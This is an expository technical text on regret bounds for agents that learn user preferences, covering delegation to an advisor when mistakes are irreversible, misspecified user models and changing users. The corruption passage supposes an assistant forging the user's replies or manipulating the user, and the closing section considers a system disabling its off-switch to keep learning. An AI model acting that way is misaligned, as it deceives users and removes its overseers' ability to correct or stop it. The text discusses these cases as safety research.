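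A designer could also create a gap by rounding rewards to the nearest 0.1, which would cause the same kind of approximation loss as a coarse list. Most near-ties would become exact ties, which APPO allows. But rounded rewards are generally no longer weighted sums of the features, so APPO's guarantee would not apply.

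## Letting the user act when mistakes cannot be undone

In the earlier bounds, a wrong action lowers the reward for only one round, and the next round starts afresh. But the effects of some mistakes last longer. If the report assistant publishes a confidential report, no later choice of format will make it private again. A trap is a state from which the agent can't recover the lost value, whatever it does afterward.

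### Why an agent can't learn about traps by trying them

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent starts in a good state with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Under the first hypothesis, $a$ keeps the agent there with a reward of 1 per round, and $b$ moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Under the second hypothesis, the two actions swap roles.

The agent has observed nothing before its first action, so it chooses $a$ with the same probability $p$ under both hypotheses. It enters the trap with probability $1-p$ under the first hypothesis and $p$ under the second. The two regrets therefore add up to about $T$, so at least one is about $T/2$ or more. In a bandit, the agent could have tried each action once and lost only 1.

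Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the world, avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the state after each one or don't count the lasting effects of earlier mistakes as regret. Kosoy points out that the algorithms behind such bounds eventually enter every trap they encounter, for instance because they explore at random. That is unacceptable in surgery or spacecraft control, unless a simulation is accurate enough to train in.

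### Handing a round to an advisor

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent delegate any round to an advisor, normally the user. The advisor acts, and the agent sees the action and what happens next. Delegating is like asking the advisor what they would do, except that the advisor's action takes effect immediately. The advisor knows the reward and how actions change the world, but the agent knows neither. This setup is a special case of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined.

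Later rewards count for less in this model. Round $n$ has weight $e^{-n/T}$, and the weights add up to about $T$, so $T$ serves as the horizon. Kosoy divides by the total weight so that every policy's value lies between 0 and 1. On this scale, losing one point of reward in a single round lowers the value by about $1/T$, while a trap removes a fixed share of the total value however large $T$ is.

The theorem needs an advisor whose mistakes become rarer as they become more harmful. Let $V(h)$ be the highest value still achievable after history $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ the highest value achievable if the next action is $a$. An advisor who takes action $a$ with probability $\alpha(a \mid h)$ is strictly $\beta$-rational if, for every history and action,

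$$\alpha(a \mid h) \;\le\; e^{-\beta\,[V(h) - Q(h,a)]}\;\max_b \alpha(b \mid h).$$

The advisor's most likely action must then be optimal, since any long-run loss would make its probability smaller than itself, which is impossible. Every other action becomes exponentially less likely as its long-run loss grows. Kosoy requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $T^{2/3}$.

If $\beta = T$, an action that loses ten full rounds' worth of reward is at most $e^{-10}$ times as likely as the user's favourite action. When each action affects only the current reward, a user who follows the Bradley-Terry model meets this condition. When there are traps, the user must also weigh the long-run consequences correctly to meet it.

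Under this assumption, Kosoy proves that there is an agent whose loss, as a share of the achievable value, goes to zero as $T$ grows, whichever hypothesis on the list is true. The list may be countably infinite. The same is true of any agent that maximises expected value under a prior with positive weight on every hypothesis.

### The rule for delegating

For a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each one specifies the environment, the reward and the advisor's behaviour. Kosoy's proof uses the following rule:

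1. Start with equal probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to every observation, including the advisor's actions.
2. Drop each hypothesis whose probability is $T^{-1/3}$ or less, and rescale the others.
3. Calculate the expected long-run loss of each action under the surviving hypotheses.
4. If the smallest expected loss is below $\lambda = 1/(\beta T^{1/3})$, take that action. Otherwise, delegate.

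The rule requires $T > N^3$, because otherwise the agent would drop every hypothesis at the start. For the list of 1,000 candidate rewards, the horizon must exceed a billion rounds.

With $T$ = 1,000,000 and $\beta$ = 100,000, the agent drops a hypothesis when its probability falls to 0.01 and acts alone only if the expected loss is below $10^{-7}$. Suppose a hypothesis with probability 0.005 predicts that an action would destroy all future value. This hypothesis would add 0.005 to the expected loss, which is 50,000 times the limit. Without the second step, the agent would keep delegating because of such unlikely dangers.

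Dropping hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks, but they are not negligible. The proof guarantees only that the probability of dropping the true hypothesis, averaged over the list, is at most $(N-1)T^{-1/3}$. With six hypotheses and a million rounds, this bound is 5%.

### Why the number of delegations is limited

The agent delegates only when every action has an expected loss of at least $\lambda$. If the advisor would behave identically under all the surviving hypotheses, its most likely action would be the same, and optimal, under each of them. That action would have zero expected loss, so the agent would not delegate. Therefore, whenever the agent delegates, the advisor's action carries some information about which hypothesis is true.

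Kosoy uses Pinsker's inequality to show how much. Write $u = \beta\lambda$, and suppose every surviving hypothesis has probability at least $u$, which the second step guarantees. With $|A|$ actions, a delegated round then provides at least

$$\frac{(1-e^{-1})^2}{8|A|^2}\,u^2$$

nats on average. The agent starts with $\ln N$ nats of uncertainty and can't remove more than that. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most

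$$\frac{8|A|^2 \ln N}{(1-e^{-1})^2}\cdot\frac{1}{u^2}.$$

This calculation is for an imaginary agent that learns which hypothesis is true whenever it is about to discard that hypothesis. The real agent behaves differently only if it discards the true hypothesis, so the earlier bound on that probability accounts for the difference.

The exponent $2/3$ comes from the choice of $u$. If the agent acts alone whenever its expected loss is below $u/\beta$, it loses at most about $Tu/\beta$ over the whole horizon. It delegates on the order of $1/u^2$ times, and the advisor's own mistakes lose at most an amount of order $1/\beta$ each time. Leaving out constants, the total is

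$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(Tu + \frac{1}{u^2}\right).$$

The two terms are equal at $u = T^{-1/3}$, where their sum is of order $T^{2/3}/\beta$. The sum goes to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $T^{2/3}$.

The same balance arose for paid questions without a gap, with the gap $\Delta$ in place of $u$ and the query cost in place of the advisor's mistakes. If $\beta$ is proportional to $T$, the agent's regret in ordinary units is again at most of order $T^{2/3}$. The earlier lower bound does not carry over, because it relied on a fixed cost for each question, whereas a delegated round loses almost nothing when the advisor is choosing between two nearly equal actions. Kosoy notes that the theorem also holds with an added penalty for each delegation, which would make the two problems more similar.

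The constants are large. With three actions, six hypotheses and a million rounds, the formula allows about 3.2 million delegations, so it guarantees nothing at that horizon.

### Could the advisor enter the trap?

In the comments on the 2017 post, one reader objected that an advisor who takes every action with positive probability will sometimes enter a trap. Kosoy replied that this probability goes to zero as $T$ grows, and gave an example with three actions. One leads to a trap with reward 0 forever, another gives reward 0 for one round, and the third gives reward 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so there are six hypotheses.

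With $T$ = 1,000,000 and $\beta$ = 100,000 again, an advisor whose mistakes are as frequent as the condition allows enters the trap with a probability of about $e^{-100{,}000}$. It is almost indifferent between the other two actions, and takes the good one only 52.5% of the time. After a few delegations, the agent has usually seen both safe actions and knows that the remaining action is the trap. It then has to learn which safe action the advisor takes more often.

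Under Kosoy's rule, the agent delegates until the less likely of the two remaining hypotheses has a probability below $T^{2/3}/\beta$, or 10%. That takes about 350 delegations on average. Afterward the agent takes the same action forever, and in this example that action is the wrong one about one time in ten. An agent that always delegated would earn 0.525 per round, compared with an average of about 0.9 under the rule. Kosoy gave this answer to another reader, who asked why the agent shouldn't leave every choice to the advisor.

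The first reader then argued that any positive chance of entering a trap makes regret linear. This is true of anytime regret, which is measured for one fixed policy at every horizon. The chance that the agent is already in a trap can only rise over time, so once it reaches some positive value $p$, regret grows at least in proportion to $pT$. Kosoy instead lets both the agent's and the advisor's policies depend on the horizon $T$. The probability $p(T)$ can then shrink as $T$ grows, so that $p(T)\,T$ grows more slowly than $T$.

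When there are traps, an agent that doesn't know the horizon can no longer rely on starting with a short guess of it and doubling that guess, because the agent accepts a higher chance of error while the guess is short and can't correct an error that leads it into a trap.

### An advisor who becomes unreliable

A human advisor can stop being a good guide if someone tampers with the channel between the user and the agent, or if the agent manipulates the user. The 2017 post calls such an advisor "corrupt". Its theorem still holds if the agent can avoid corruption for much longer than $T$ rounds with almost no loss of value, and if the advisor is also extremely careful to avoid it. Until it is corrupted, the advisor must act as though, once corruption happens, the agent will do the worst possible thing forever. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, since the agent may have learned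 enough by the time of corruption to continue without the advisor.

A revised version, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017), uses the loss that the advisor appears to assign to each action. If the advisor takes $a$ with $e^{-\beta L}$ times the probability of its most likely action, then $L$ is the apparent loss of $a$. The theorem requires that, whatever policy the agent follows, the total apparent loss is at least the total true loss, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as $T$ grows. A corrupted advisor may treat harmful actions as harmless, provided that the actions leading to corruption had apparent losses large enough to offset the harm it ignores.

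For example, the report assistant might be able to forge the user's replies. If the user never does this when acting in the assistant's place, the assistant gets evidence that forgery is harmful before it has forged any replies. The revised condition also covers partial corruption, in which the advisor underrates each loss by a limited amount. But if an action the user regards as routine corrupts the user's judgment, the user's earlier behaviour gives no warning, and the guarantee fails.

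The advisor may also be unsure how the world works. If the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent eventually does as well as the best policy judged by those beliefs. The advisor must still act almost optimally on these beliefs from the start, which is unrealistic for someone who is still learning to act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer preferences from such a learner.

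### A weaker assumption when the agent sees the reward

In a second post from 2017, Kosoy asks much less of the advisor but lets the agent see the reward. The 2019 paper develops this version for a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. Its advisor is "$\epsilon$-sane", which means two things:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run.
- In every state, the advisor takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

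In the two-action example at the start, a sane advisor always takes the safe action, so the agent learns which action is safe by delegating once. In general, a sane advisor can choose poor actions most of the time, as long as they do no permanent harm.

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling. About every $T^{1/4}$ rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates. This check produces the delegations that Thompson sampling alone would never choose. The agent again drops hypotheses with low probability, now at a threshold of order $T^{-1/4}$.

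In ordinary units, Kosoy proves a regret bound of

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + |A|\right)(\bar t + 1)\right)^{1/4} T^{3/4},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\bar t$ measures how much a mistake that isn't fatal can cost. The number of delegations is typically of order $T^{1/4}$. The exponent $3/4$ balances several losses, including those from dropping the true hypothesis, following a wrong one and delegating.

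The bound contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, whereas many of the earlier bounds depend only on the logarithm of $N$. Part of this factor arises because a bound on the average over hypotheses must be multiplied by $N$ to hold for every hypothesis. With three hypotheses, three actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls below $T$ only after about 10,000 rounds, even if $C = 1$ and $\bar t = 0$. With 1,000 hypotheses, this takes about $10^{20}$ rounds.

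The theorem also assumes that the reward is a known function of the state. Its hypotheses differ in how actions change the state and in how the advisor behaves. The result is therefore about avoiding traps and is of little help in learning what the user wants.

A commenter on the second 2017 post suggested that the result might apply only to ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The commenter pointed out that one of the proofs discards states the agent can't reach from its starting state, which might leave only one state. Kosoy did not reply there, but the objection seems mistaken. Discarding states the agent could never visit doesn't change the problem, and a trap the agent could enter stays in the model even if the agent can't leave it.

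A more serious limit is that a sane advisor may not reveal enough outside this finite setting. Suppose an agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ in each round until it takes a third action, "commit". Under one hypothesis, its later rewards depend on how often it chose $a$, and under the other, on how often it chose $b$. One wrong choice reduces the total reward very little, so an advisor could toss a coin between $a$ and $b$ and still seem sane. The agent would then see the same behaviour under both hypotheses until it had committed, when it would be too late to change its choices.

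*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. In general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online model, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero. This result covers some infinite classes, which the $N^{3/2}$ bound does not.

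### Rewards that take an experiment to measure

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, returns to hidden rewards but removes the advisor. The agent can estimate its reward at any time by running an experiment, though this may mean giving up some reward. Asking a person is one such experiment. In one example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see what each ball is made of but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs one.

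Some hidden rewards are impossible to learn even without traps. Suppose one action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If no observation or experiment distinguishes the two states, the agent can never learn which action is better. The report assistant had the same problem when it could ask only "A or B?".

Kosoy therefore considers rewards that depend only on what the agent could observe by interacting with the world. If such a reward varies continuously, and the reward of a random mixture of states is the average of their rewards, then some experiment gives an estimate of it that is correct on average. If the expected length of the experiment also stays below a fixed limit, regret averaged over the prior is of order $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$, which matches the worst-case rate for questions that carry a penalty, up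 to the logarithmic factor.

The bound also grows with the bias span, the largest difference in total future reward between two starting states. If one of these states is a trap, the difference grows with $T$ and the bound no longer applies.

| Setting | Does the agent see the reward? | Traps | Main assumption | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a $\beta$-rational advisor | No | Allowed | The advisor's mistakes become exponentially rarer as they become more harmful | $T^{2/3}$ if $\beta$ is proportional to $T$ |
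| Delegation to a sane advisor | Yes | Allowed | The advisor never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Reward measured by experiment | Only through experiments | Excluded | Experiments have bounded expected length | $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$ |

### What takes the place of the gap

None of these bounds depends on a gap, and none is logarithmic. In a simple case, though, keeping the error probability below $1/T$ gives a logarithmic bound even with traps, because the earlier proof already allowed for a wrong choice losing 1 in every remaining round, the largest loss a trap can cause.

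In the three-action example, Kosoy's rule stops delegating while the chance of error is still about 10%, and its regret over a million rounds is about 100,000. If the agent instead uses the likelihood-ratio test with the threshold $NT$, it needs about 3,100 delegations. The advisor takes the worse safe action in 47.5% of them, so the regret is about 1,500. Kosoy chose the rule to prove that learning is possible in very general environments, not to minimise regret in an example like this one.

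The answer gap here is the difference in how often the advisor takes each action under the two hypotheses. It depends on $\beta$ times the long-run loss from the worse action. A one-round mistake loses about $1/T$, so the gap depends on $\beta/T$. When $\beta/T$ is small, the test needs about $2(T/\beta)^2\ln(NT)$ delegations. If $\beta$ is proportional to $T$, the gap stays fixed and regret is logarithmic. If $\beta$ grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, the gap shrinks almost as fast as $T^{-1/3}$, and the number of delegations grows almost as fast as $T^{2/3}$.

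For a sane advisor, $\epsilon$ has the same role as the answer gap. Suppose an action is optimal under one hypothesis and leads to a trap under another. The advisor takes it with probability greater than $\epsilon$ if the first hypothesis is true, and never takes it if the second is true. Once the agent sees the advisor take the action, it knows the action is safe. If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the action is optimal, the chance that the advisor doesn't take it in 132 delegations is below one in a million. The number of delegations needed grows like $\ln(T)/\epsilon$, so regret can be logarithmic in this case too.

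Both calculations assume that the agent faces the same choice in every round and can gather all its evidence before acting alone. In a larger environment, the agent may need a long time to reach the state that distinguishes two hypotheses, or may be able to reach it only by taking an action that is fatal under one of them. A general theorem would need every delegation the agent still has to make to provide some minimum amount of information. Whether such a condition gives logarithmic regret in all finite environments with traps appears to be open.

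## Checking the assumptions about the user and the list

The logarithmic bound depends on realizability, the assumption that the true reward is on the agent's list and that the user's answers follow the assumed model. A designer can't confirm this before meeting the user. The answers often show when the assumption is false, but only if the agent asks suitable questions and looks at more than the relative odds of the hypotheses.

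### A user outside the list

Suppose the report assistant works for a user whose rewards are 0.7 for format A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. None of the three hypotheses has these values. The assistant keeps asking "A or C?" until the likelihood ratio is high enough. Under the linear link, this user answers "A" 80% of the time, which is closer to the 85% that $\theta_1$ predicts than to the 65% that $\theta_2$ predicts. Each answer moves the log odds toward $\theta_1$ by 0.045 on average. After about 230 answers, the odds against $\theta_2$ pass the threshold of 30,000 to 1.

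The assistant then sends format A in every remaining round, although the user prefers B. It loses 0.2 per round, so its regret is about 2,070 over 10,000 rounds and about 200,000 over a million.

More answers to the same question would only make the assistant more confident in $\theta_1$. In the long run, Bayes' rule favours the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the user's actual answers. This divergence is 0.009 for $\theta_1$ and 0.054 for $\theta_2$. High odds for $\theta_1$ show only that it predicts these answers better than the other hypotheses do. It may still predict them poorly or recommend the wrong format.

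The assumed link can also be wrong. The last column of the table describes a user whose reward is $\theta_1$ but who answers according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Question | $\theta_1$ predicts | $\theta_2$ predicts | User outside the list | $\theta_1$ user with Bradley-Terry answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| A or B? | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B or C? | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

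When this user answers "A or C?", the assistant settles on $\theta_2$ after about 100 answers, as quickly as it would identify the true reward with a linear user. It then sends B and loses 0.3 per round, even though the true reward was on its list.

### Testing the winning hypothesis

The assistant can catch both mistakes by testing the winning hypothesis on a question it hasn't used yet. It asks the new question $n$ times and compares the share of first answers with the predicted probability. If the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more, it rejects the hypothesis. By Hoeffding's inequality,

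$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

answers keep the chance of rejecting a correct hypothesis to at most $1/T$. With the same number of answers, a user whose true probability is at least $2\varepsilon$ from the prediction passes the test with probability at most $1/T$.

For "A or B?", $\theta_1$ predicts 0.65, while the user outside the list answers "A" with probability 0.40. With $\varepsilon = 0.125$ and 10,000 rounds, the test takes 317 answers and adds about 158 to the regret. For the Bradley-Terry user, the same test rejects $\theta_2$ about 96% of the time. Testing the user outside the list with more "A or C?" questions would take about 7,900 answers, because the two probabilities for that question, 0.80 and 0.85, are close. The number of answers grows only with $\ln T$, so regret stays logarithmic for users on the list.

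The user outside the list picks B over A 60% of the time, so the same 317 answers also show which of the two formats is better. The assistant can switch to B and compare it with C, which takes about 30 more questions. This reduces its total regret over 10,000 rounds from 2,070 to about 290. The method works with any link under which the user picks the better option more than half the time, but it isn't practical for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses.

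Asking more than one kind of question from the start also helps. For the user whose reward is not on the list, each answer to "A or B?" favours $\theta_2$ over $\theta_1$ by 0.129 on average, while each answer to "A or C?" favours $\theta_1$ by only 0.045 on average. An assistant that asked both questions equally often would have settled on $\theta_2$, which is still not the user's true reward, but it would have recommended format B, the right choice.

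A designer can also use hypotheses that leave some questions open. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) describes one such approach, Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might predict that the odd-numbered bits in a sequence are all zero and allow any pattern in the even-numbered ones. For the report assistant, a hypothesis could specify how the user compares A with C without implying anything about B. The assistant would then have to ask about B before ruling it out.

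### Weak or biased answers in some contexts

Answers can also be poor guides in only some contexts. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in certain "hard" contexts, which make up a share $\alpha$ of all contexts. Elsewhere the answers are fair coin flips. In the hard contexts, the probability of a given answer is $\frac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\frac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. Let $\gamma$ be the average loss per context from following the best policy for the wrong world. After $n$ randomly drawn contexts in which the agent may ask a question, its expected loss per context in at least one of the worlds is no less than

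$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

Here $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ is the information per answer in a hard context, which is about $8\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The proof is like that of the earlier lower bound on the number of questions, except that only a share $\alpha$ of the contexts can provide information.

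Suppose 5% of reports are for the board, and the user picks the better format for those reports 60% of the time. Then $\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa(\varepsilon) = 0.081$. The lower bound is $0.17\gamma$ after 100 reports and $0.004\gamma$ after 1,000. It falls to 1% of $\gamma$ after about 790 reports. If only 1% of reports were for the board and the user picked the better format for them 55% of the time, this would take about 16,000 reports.

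Gaikwad calls the answers in hard contexts biased, but in the proof they are only weak, meaning that a user in either world picks the better action slightly more than half the time. Enough answers will therefore identify the world. Under the paper's formal definition, however, the user picks the better action with probability $\frac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\frac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. Because the better action also differs between the worlds, the answers would then have the same distribution in both, and no number of questions could tell the worlds apart.

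That second case is what people usually mean by bias. For example, one user wants format A for board reports and says so 60% of the time. Another wants B but also says "A" 60% of the time, because colleagues expect A. The assistant sees the same pattern from both, so it can't reliably serve both. Testing answer frequencies won't help, because the biased user's answers match a hypothesis on the list. The designer needs other evidence, such as how useful a sample of board reports turned out to be.

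When answers are weak, Gaikwad proposes a "calibration oracle" that flags hard contexts so that the agent can ask only there. With a perfect flag, about $\ln(\gamma/\eta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ answers bring the expected loss below $\eta$. In the board-report example, getting the expected loss below 1% of $\gamma$ takes about 230 answers. Only 5% of reports are for the board, so the assistant would have to wait for about 4,600 reports to collect them.

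The upper bound with the flag and the lower bound depend on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way, so the theorems don't show that the flag shortens this wait. The flag does reduce the number of questions. At 0.5 per question, 230 questions add 115 to the regret, compared with 2,300 for asking about every report. A flag that misses half of the board reports doubles the wait. Gaikwad suggests training the flag on a small audited sample and describes simulations to test the idea, but the paper has placeholders in place of the results.

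### Users who change

In the basic model, the true hypothesis never changes. Suppose instead that the user's reward is $\theta_1$ for the first 5,000 rounds and $\theta_2$ for the next 5,000. An assistant that stopped asking early keeps sending format A and loses 0.2 per round after the change, or 1,000 in total.

To detect the change, it has to ask again. Suppose it asks a block of $m$ questions every $L$ rounds, and a wrong format loses $\ell$ per round. The blocks add about $cmT/L$ to the regret. The assistant may also lose up to $\ell L$ before the next block reveals the change. The sum of the two is smallest at

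$$L = \sqrt{\frac{cmT}{\ell}}, \qquad \text{where it equals } 2\sqrt{cm\ell T}.$$

With 81 "A or B?" questions per block, the assistant should ask a block about every 1,420 rounds, which gives a total regret of about 570. Over a million rounds, it needs longer blocks, and the total regret is about 6,800. If it never asks again over those million rounds and the change comes halfway through, the total is 100,000.

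Since $m$ grows like $\ln T$, this plan has regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln T}$, so regret is no longer logarithmic when protecting against even one change this way. With $V$ changes, regret is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{V}$. If the user changes at a steady rate, $V$ is proportional to $T$ and regret is linear again, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Users who are still learning

A user may not know at first which format works best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an agent that watches a person learn by trial and error. The person sees the rewards, but the agent sees only the person's actions. If the person's own regret over $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, an agent that always copies the person's previous action loses at most $1 + f(T)$. With $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the agent loses at most 101 over 10,000 rounds. When there are several states, the agent copies the person's last action in the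 same state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus $f(T)$.

The agent may still learn very little about the full reward. A user who always chooses format A might dislike B and C or might be indifferent among all three. Any estimate of the reward is far from the truth in at least one of these cases, so the total estimation error can grow linearly even while the agent always acts correctly. This error doesn't matter as long as the available formats stay the same, but if format A became unavailable, the agent wouldn't know whether to send B or C.

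The results are better for a user who follows a Boltzmann rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward times a constant. Such a user still chooses inferior actions occasionally, and chooses the better ones among them more often, so the frequencies reveal the differences in reward between all the actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the user's total estimation error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the agent's does too, up to a logarithmic factor, provided the user keeps trying every action often enough.

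These agents observe the user in every round, but an agent that learns only from questions must also decide when to ask. If a user answers according to $\theta_2$ for the first 200 rounds and $\theta_1$ afterward, an assistant that asks all its questions at the start will probably settle on format B and lose 0.3 in every round after the change. Asking repeated blocks of questions would let the assistant detect this change, or any other, and correct its choice.

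### Moods and other internal states

The proofs require answers to be independent given the true hypothesis, but a user's mood can affect many answers in a row. Suppose a $\theta_2$ user answers "A" to "A or C?" 85% of the time on good days and 45% on bad days. If good and bad days are equally common, the average is 65%, which is the rate under $\theta_2$. But an assistant that asks a hundred questions on a single good day will get "A" about 85% of the time and conclude that $\theta_1$ is true. It then loses 0.2 in every later round.

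The assistant can detect the failure by comparing answers from different days. With 25 questions a day, a share of 65% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so daily shares near 85% and 45% are too far apart to be chance. The simplest remedy is to ask a few questions on each of many days, because when answers vary by day, the number of days matters more than the number of questions.

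*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) includes such hidden states in its model. In one example, a person reads a language model's output, and their amusement or frustration so far affects how satisfied they are with the next passage. An agent could treat the whole conversation as its current state, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length.

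Kausik and colleagues instead assume that an unknown rule from a known class determines the internal state from the observed history. They prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and replace the exponential dependence on length with a polynomial one. They also show that a simple way of converting an algorithm for ratings into one for comparisons doesn't achieve sublinear regret, and they give a conversion that does.

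This approach still requires realizability, meaning that the right rule must belong to the known class. It can represent frustration caused by something the assistant wrote, but not a bad mood after a poor night's sleep, because nothing in the observed history determines that mood.

### Users who adapt to the agent

A user may also notice how the assistant reacts and change how they communicate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study assistance games in which both sides learn. In each round, the human has one of $N$ preferences and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see their shared reward. The human's actions have no agreed meaning at the start, so the two have to develop a way of communicating as they play. The preference can change every round, as long as the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do.

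The benchmark is the best joint policy in hindsight, a fixed rule for the human together with a fixed rule for the assistant. Regret is measured against a fraction of its reward:

$$\left(1 - \frac1e\right) \times (\text{reward of the best joint policy}) - (\text{reward earned}).$$

The fraction is about 0.632. If the best joint policy earns 0.9 per round, or 9,000 over 10,000 rounds, the benchmark is about 5,690. Sublinear regret against this benchmark therefore still allows a constant loss per round compared with the best policy.

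Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a regret bound of $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the human and the assistant learn separately. The human plans for both but rarely changes the plan, so the assistant has time to adapt to each version. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a new policy through a sequence of actions, the bound improves to $\sqrt{T}$, again up to logarithmic factors. With three actions on each side, the $T^{3/4}$ bound exceeds the total possible reward until $T$ is in the billions, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

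Unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can have a sublinear regret bound that is polynomial in the size of the game against a larger fraction. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. In the corresponding game, the human has $k$ signals, each preference is an element, and each assistant response is a set. A response succeeds if its set contains the current preference. Choosing the best meaning for each signal is then the same as choosing the best $k$ sets.

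When preferences can respond to play, more computing power doesn't prevent linear regret. Suppose there are three preferences, the human has two signals, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 for naming the current preference. A fixed code for the two most common preferences, chosen in hindsight, earns at least $2T/3$. But in each round, at least one of the three preferences has at most a 50% chance of being understood. If the current preference is always the one least likely to be understood, the players earn at most $T/2$ on average, so their regret against the best joint policy is at least $T/6$. The same argument gives linear regret against a $1-1/e$ fraction of the best joint policy's reward when there are at least five preferences and one signal fewer than preferences.

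A real user probably won't change preferences in the most harmful way possible, but one who tires of each format soon after the assistant learns to send it would have a similar effect. A longer initial phase of questions wouldn't fix this.

### Can an agent finish exploring?

Jeon and Van Roy object to the idea that an agent can "finish exploring". Exactly identifying the continuous parameters in their model would take infinite information, and each observation provides only a finite amount. They consider this property essential to a realistic model, and call the assumption that an agent could fully identify its environment in finite time "preposterous" for superintelligent systems. They also worry that training before deployment will miss rare but fatal cases.

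A finite list avoids the first problem, because the agent needs only a finite amount of information to tell the candidate rewards apart. It can stop asking once the remaining chance of error is small enough.

The objection applies more strongly to the list. The loss from a coarse grid adds up over the rounds, so a list that is accurate enough for 10,000 rounds may be too coarse for a million. A finer list, however, may have a smaller gap.

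### A guarantee for users the agent can't model

Kosoy, whose work on delegation also relies on realizability, accepts that such a bound guarantees nothing if the user is too complex for the agent to model. The agent might find patterns that only partly describe the user, and act on them. Kosoy worries that an agent could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not capable enough to understand why it shouldn't.

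Kosoy's second criterion compares the agent with a fairly safe baseline policy. For any event $S$ that the agent could observe, one plan follows the baseline until $S$ happens, and another follows the learning agent until $S$ happens. Both then switch to the policy that is best according to the user's beliefs. The agent's "dangerousness" for $S$ is the expected value of the first plan minus that of the second. It should be low for every $S$, even when the agent's model of the user is wrong. Without the switch, the criterion could miss an agent that does well now but destroys opportunities that a better system could have used later.

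Suppose the report assistant's baseline is to send format B every time. The assistant switches from B to A only if the user chooses A in at least 57.5% of 819 direct comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the assistant has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching if the user actually prefers B. It has at most the same chance of staying with B for a $\theta_1$ user, who picks A 65% of the time.

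The comparisons add about 410 to the regret, which is the most the user outside the list can expect to lose compared with the baseline, apart from a tiny chance of a wrong switch. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, that user lost about 2,070. The list helped the designer choose the question and the threshold, but users who prefer B are protected even if the list is wrong, as long as they pick the better format at least half the time and their answers are independent.

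Kosoy gives a similar reason for thinking the criterion can be met in general. If an agent samples questions from a fixed distribution and checks that it predicts the answers, it gains reliable evidence without any prior over users. When it can't predict them, it can still follow the baseline. But Kosoy also points out that the criterion may be impossible to meet if safety depends on answers that survive every counterargument. An agent may learn how a user will answer a question without being able to show that no counterargument would change the user's mind.

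### Does low regret make an agent accept correction?

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. Kosoy's approach suggests an indirect argument for corrigibility. If the objective penalises an agent for taking control of its off-switch, and a regret bound guarantees that the agent's score is nearly optimal, then the agent won't take control of the switch.

Byrnes suspects that this argument hides the hard part of the problem. Byrnes thinks a very capable system must do more than update probabilities on a list. It must also invent new concepts, which requires trying out ideas, setting itself subgoals and learning which ways of thinking are productive. Such a system might decide to disable its off-switch because staying on helps it learn. A proof of low regret would then have to rule out this behaviour directly, so the bound couldn't be used to rule it out.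 Byrnes states low confidence in the post and supports Kosoy's research despite these doubts.

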